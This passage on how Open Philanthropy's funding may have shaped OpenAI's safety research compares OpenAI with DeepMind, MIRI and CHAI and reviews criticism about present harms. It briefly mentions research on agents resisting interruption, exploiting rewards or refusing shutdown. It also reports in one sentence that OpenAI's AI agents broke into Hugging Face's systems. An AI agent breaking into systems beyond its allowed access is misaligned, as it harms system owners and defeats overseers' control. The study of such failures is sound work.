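When Anthropic was founded, it became an obvious candidate for the help OpenAI had promised to give a safety-conscious rival, but the two companies have competed fiercely. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that by April 2026 Anthropic's valuation was on a par with OpenAI's.

The New Yorker suggested that OpenAI had arguably reached the point where the clause applied in June 2025, when Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started". However, OpenAI would also have had to accept that a suitable rival was closer to AGI, which Altman did not concede in that statement. According to Tech Brew, insiders say the Charter no longer guides what the company does.

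OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns when it reorganised in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a 26% stake in the new company.

In April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include a promise to stop competing. Altman wrote that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That wording could cover a joint pause, which the Charter had not mentioned, but it does not commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

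OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the old promise, however. In June 2026 its website still carried the Charter with the merge-and-assist clause, while OpenAI (2026) said in its policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. These pages did not make clear whether the Charter or the principles would prevail if the two conflicted.

OpenAI's leaders have also described competition more favourably. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed a starting point for safety standards that AI developers would share.

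## Comparing OpenAI's safety research with groups funded differently

Amodei and Christiano had worked out many of their ideas before the grant, but Open Philanthropy's money could still have affected which ones OpenAI pursued. If it did, OpenAI's safety research should look less like that of a similar laboratory without the grant and more like the work of other groups that Open Philanthropy funded. DeepMind and MIRI are the best comparisons. DeepMind was also trying to build AGI, but Google paid for its safety team. Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, which did very different research from OpenAI's.

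### DeepMind: similar research without the grant

In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI and DeepMind both concentrated on reinforcement learning across many environments, which probably set them apart from other institutions. He thought the two labs' focus on safety was "actually pretty similar" too.

OpenAI's main safety result that year, the paper on learning from human preferences, came from a collaboration with DeepMind. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, said that his organisation was not funding the collaboration or directly involved in it. He admired the research and had reason to claim some credit for it, so his statement is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not arrange the collaboration, although its general support may have covered some of OpenAI's costs.

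The two teams wrote that paper together, so it doesn't show that they would have chosen the same topic independently. DeepMind's other work is a fairer test. By the end of 2018 its researchers had published a set of simple simulated worlds for testing whether an agent resists interruption, causes side effects, exploits its reward function or fails in unfamiliar conditions. They had also proposed a way to measure side effects, in which an agent loses reward for putting situations permanently out of reach. An agent would lose reward for smashing a vase, which it could not undo, but not for moving one, which it could put back. Their plan for learning reward functions included training AI assistants to help a person judge a more capable system, an idea close to Christiano's amplification.

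DeepMind therefore worked on the same central problem as OpenAI without receiving the grant. It also covered research topics on Open Philanthropy's May 2016 list that OpenAI's three main safety papers did not. Karnofsky had wanted research on agents that avoid "behavior with unreasonably far-reaching impacts", and DeepMind developed a measure of side effects for this purpose. If the grant had steered OpenAI towards the list, OpenAI should have followed it more closely than DeepMind did.

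DeepMind did have some ties to Open Philanthropy, however. According to Dewey, some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors worked there. Jan Leike, one of DeepMind's main safety researchers, had also been affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded. The comparison shows that a laboratory could do this research without the grant, but not what a laboratory with no connection to the same advisors would have done.

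### MIRI: the same funder, different research

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and, in October 2017, awarded it another $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand, before anyone built a very capable AI, how such a system should reason and make decisions. Most of their work was mathematics.

One of MIRI's main results, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, until a computer has calculated the trillionth digit of pi, it should give a probability of about one in ten that the digit is a 7. The method treats each statement as a contract that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and takes the contract's price as the probability. It sets prices so that no trader with a realistic amount of computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.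 A trader who could do so would have found a pattern that the prices did not reflect. This research is far more theoretical than OpenAI's experiments in which people compared clips of a robot.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's research despite doubting its value. In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, staff wrote that they were still sceptical because of the balance of their technical advisors' opinions. They had changed their minds about the size of the grant largely because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Taking into account how different MIRI's work was from other safety research, they now thought it had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, probably a larger share than they covered at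 OpenAI.

A group that depended so heavily on one funder had a strong reason to follow that funder's preferences. MIRI took some interest in machine learning. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* includes a problem that Christiano had named "informed oversight". If an AI system writes a story, it may be easier for the system to plagiarise than for a person to detect the plagiarism, so the system should also produce a report that helps the person check its work. But most of what MIRI published in 2017 was still the earlier kind of mathematics.

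In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private, and it published almost nothing that year. Open Philanthropy still recommended another $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy's staff may have seen some of the private work, but a funder that wanted to control MIRI's agenda would still have had good reason to stop funding it.

### Choosing groups and changing their research

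Another grantee, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, better fits the claim about steering. Its researchers studied how a machine can infer people's goals, and why a robot that is uncertain about those goals might let people switch it off. If a person reaches for the switch, the robot can take this as evidence that it is doing something wrong. This research is close to OpenAI's work on learning from human preferences. But the centre's founder, Stuart Russell, and his colleagues began it before the centre opened in August 2016.

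| Group | Open Philanthropy's money by the end of 2017 | Main safety research, 2016 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | Learning from comparisons, amplification, debate |
| DeepMind | None | Learning from comparisons, side effects, tests of unsafe behaviour |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.6 million | Inferring people's goals, accepting being switched off |
| MIRI | $4.25 million | Mathematics of reasoning and decisions |

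Open Philanthropy funding didn't reliably predict what a group studied. DeepMind worked on learning what people want but had no such funding, while MIRI was funded and worked on something else. A funder can also influence a field by choosing which existing programmes to expand, without changing any of them. MIRI's grant looks like an example, since Open Philanthropy valued the research partly because it was unusual. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that much of its other work on AI risk also prioritised building up the field over supporting particular topics.

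Open Philanthropy was more active with university researchers. Dewey described a "hands-on" approach in which staff spent a lot of time talking to professors and students, because the problems they cared about were "a little bit unusual and a little bit difficult to communicate about". Staff also held a workshop for grantees and potential grantees, and were pleased that people began to approach familiar subjects from an angle closer to alignment. This is direct evidence that Open Philanthropy sometimes tried to change what researchers worked on. It had much less reason to do so at OpenAI, whose safety researchers had helped explain the problems to Open Philanthropy.

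Four groups are too few to rule out a modest effect of funding, and they were not independent of each other. Farquhar noted in early 2017 that several key researchers had moved from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers who change employers take their interests with them, so two laboratories can end up with similar agendas even if their funders differ. The comparison is also little evidence of how the grant affected the amount of safety research, since OpenAI might have studied the same problems with fewer people without the grant.

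### Four routes of influence

Open Philanthropy could have influenced OpenAI's research through money, the board seat, advice or recruitment. Each route should have left different evidence.

| Route | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Money | More researchers and computing; new topics if the funder set conditions or OpenAI guessed its preferences | The team gained about four people by November 2018; Open Philanthropy published no conditions on topics |
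| Board seat | Projects that began, grew or ended because of a board decision | Karnofsky reportedly objected to changes in OpenAI's legal form; no known decision concerned a safety topic |
| Advice | Ideas that Open Philanthropy held before OpenAI's researchers did | The researchers usually had the ideas first |
| Recruitment | New staff who already shared the funder's concerns | At least one later recruit did, but so did Amodei and Christiano, who joined before the grant |

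Researchers may adapt to a donor's preferences without being told to. Amodei knew who funded OpenAI, as he told Wiblin that its main donors were Musk, Altman and, through Good Ventures, Moskovitz. But he had little need to guess what Open Philanthropy wanted, because he was one of the people it consulted.

Debate is the topic that the grant is most likely to have helped create, because it is the only one of OpenAI's three main methods that seems to date from after the grant. General support could have paid the salary of debate's lead author, Geoffrey Irving. However, OpenAI could probably have afforded one more researcher without the grant, and the idea grew out of Christiano's work on amplification.

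Karnofsky was wary of giving technical advice. In May 2016 he warned that encouraging particular lines of research without enough support from leading machine learning researchers could lead people to take the whole subject less seriously. An adviser with this view would be more likely to ask OpenAI for more safety research than to tell it which experiments to run.

Recruitment probably had the most influence on research topics. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a discussion that July, records Amodei's view that the field had many more promising directions than researchers. The directions people explored therefore depended heavily on their own interests. In a team of two, one new member could change the agenda more than a large donation.

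But this route did not depend on the grant. OpenAI's safety staff joined largely through effective altruism and existing friendships, and Open Philanthropy's training schemes came too late to explain the team's early work. In 2017 Dewey was still planning a fellowship for PhD students. By the end of 2018 the fellowship was supporting seven students, for $1.1 million over five years, and little of their published work was about safety.

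### How the advisors influenced the funder

In October 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, Amodei and Karnofsky discussed AI safety with MIRI and Jacob Steinhardt, later a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI's technical problems were likely to be valuable. MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser then invited objections from Steinhardt and Amodei.

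By May 2016 Open Philanthropy was working with several technical advisors to identify the most important technical problems, and hoped to offer substantial funding for research on them. Karnofsky wrote that his staff were starting with close contacts and would consult more widely later. His own list of problems that month drew on Christiano's blog posts.

The paper by Amodei and colleagues appeared the next month. In a post on 22 June, nine months before the grant, Karnofsky recommended it to anyone who wanted to know "what sorts of research we would be most excited to fund", and disclosed that four of its authors were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy.

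Karnofsky relied on researchers for a reasonable motive: he thought they were better placed than his own staff to judge which problems were tractable and who did good work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had helped to fund a round of Future of Life Institute grants, and he said it would not have taken part if nontechnical staff had chosen the winners. But some of the experts who helped to define good safety research also stood to benefit from the definition. If they had overlooked an important problem, Open Philanthropy might have overlooked it too, and then seen OpenAI's papers as confirmation that it was funding the right work.

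Open Philanthropy made the MIRI grant even though most of the advisors' opinions and arguments counted against it, so the advisors could not dictate its decisions. But they influenced even this one. Staff trusted the positive review of logical induction partly because at least one close advisor considered the reviewer an outstanding researcher.

Before the grant, therefore, the researchers mostly influenced the funder. Afterwards, each could have influenced the other, as Karnofsky visited OpenAI and Open Philanthropy hoped to learn from the partnership. But there is no known case of OpenAI's safety team adopting a technical problem because Open Philanthropy suggested it.

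### How donors judged the results

A private donor who reviewed AI safety research every December, to help others decide where to give, thought highly of OpenAI's work. In 2017 the donor considered the human preferences paper possibly the best of the year and was surprised by how well its method worked. Several practical papers on imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert, had also helped convince the donor that Christiano's broader approach was a promising way to bring safety into mainstream machine learning. The donor counted about 95 papers that responded to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which suggests that Amodei and his co-authors influenced far more people than OpenAI employed.

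In 2018 the donor rated the papers on amplification and debate excellent, though the amplification paper would have been clearer with an example involving a real person. But the donor gave OpenAI no money and doubted that small donations would make much difference to such a well-funded laboratory.

These reviews compared safety groups' published work with their budgets. The reviewer was not completely independent of the community, with friends at several of the groups and a history of yearly donations to MIRI that ended in 2018, when MIRI stopped publishing. The reviewer also worried that research which made current systems safer without solving the harder problems would probably bring unsafe AI sooner.

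The reviews also covered whether anyone else would have done the same research. MIRI did very well on this test, because few people outside it would have chosen its mathematical problems. OpenAI's work on human preferences does less well, since DeepMind was already a partner in it. If DeepMind would have continued alone, Open Philanthropy's money made less difference to the field than the quality of OpenAI's papers suggests.

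### The criticism about present harms

Comparing OpenAI with DeepMind can't reveal a problem that both laboratories neglected. Some critics argue that funders worried about existential risk directed attention to speculative dangers and away from harm that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions about people.

The journalist Karen Hao, in the chapter *Gods and Demons* of her 2025 book on OpenAI, describes effective altruism as a philosophy that taught people to focus on the far future instead of the present. She writes that many of OpenAI's safety staff were early followers, and that expected-value reasoning made "theoretical rogue AI" a priority no matter how unlikely it was. She also describes a closed social circle whose members mostly worked, lived and dated within the movement.

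Most of the funding Hao describes came after 2017, however, so it cannot explain what OpenAI's safety team studied that year. Funding for this kind of safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Hao attributes the increase largely to Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the wider AI safety community, including its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had become a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They contrasted it with AI ethics, whose researchers emphasise well-documented present harms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety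 and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about "epistemic monoculture" from their study and proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to challenge it.

The overlap between Open Philanthropy's advisors and OpenAI's safety team fits this description well. But people who shared a concern about existential risk could disagree sharply about methods. In 2018 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that amplification would probably lose a little alignment in every round, and that finding a version that lost none would be about as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. And Ahmed and her colleagues were studying how a community sustains itself, not whether any one grant changed its research.

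The editors of the special issue that carried their study made the broader claim that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appeared to limit what computer scientists could say in mainstream publications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Comparing OpenAI with DeepMind can't test this claim, because Google is part of the technology industry, just as Musk and Moskovitz are.

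*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock market listings. The 2017 grant to OpenAI came from a Facebook fortune, but money made at AI laboratories may soon help to fund the groups that investigate them, which raises a new question about those groups' independence.

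The critics are right about Open Philanthropy's priorities. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote publicly that Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on risks such as job losses and inequality, because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much weight a funder should give to an unlikely catastrophe. The technical agenda was older than the grant. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning philosophical worries about existential risk into a research programme.

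Amodei answered that present and future failures have the same causes. He told Wiblin that what could go wrong with an AGI could also go wrong with "a very simple agent playing a video game", because either could have a badly specified goal. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, he said that an intelligent system has to make predictions, act on them and pursue complex goals. Researchers had made much more progress on predictions and actions than on goals. In 2017 this gap mainly limited what people could use AI for, but it could become dangerous if it continued to grow. He expected companies to pay for some of the research, but too little of it, because most of the benefit lay in the future.

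The speech recognition system that failed with British and Indian accents supports his case, because it was unreliable on unfamiliar data and also served some groups of people worse than others. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses several definitions of safety research, and the simplest includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on this failure would qualify under that definition whether the researcher's main concern was fairness or AGI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition.

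Amodei's answer applies less well to other present harms. A hiring program trained on prejudiced managers' past decisions may reliably repeat their prejudice. Asking the same managers to compare candidates would not help, because the program would learn the prejudice from their comparisons. A surveillance system that works exactly as a repressive government intends has no technical fault to correct. OpenAI's safety team tested its methods on video games, simulated robots, small computer science problems and handwritten digits, so any benefit to people already affected by such systems was indirect.
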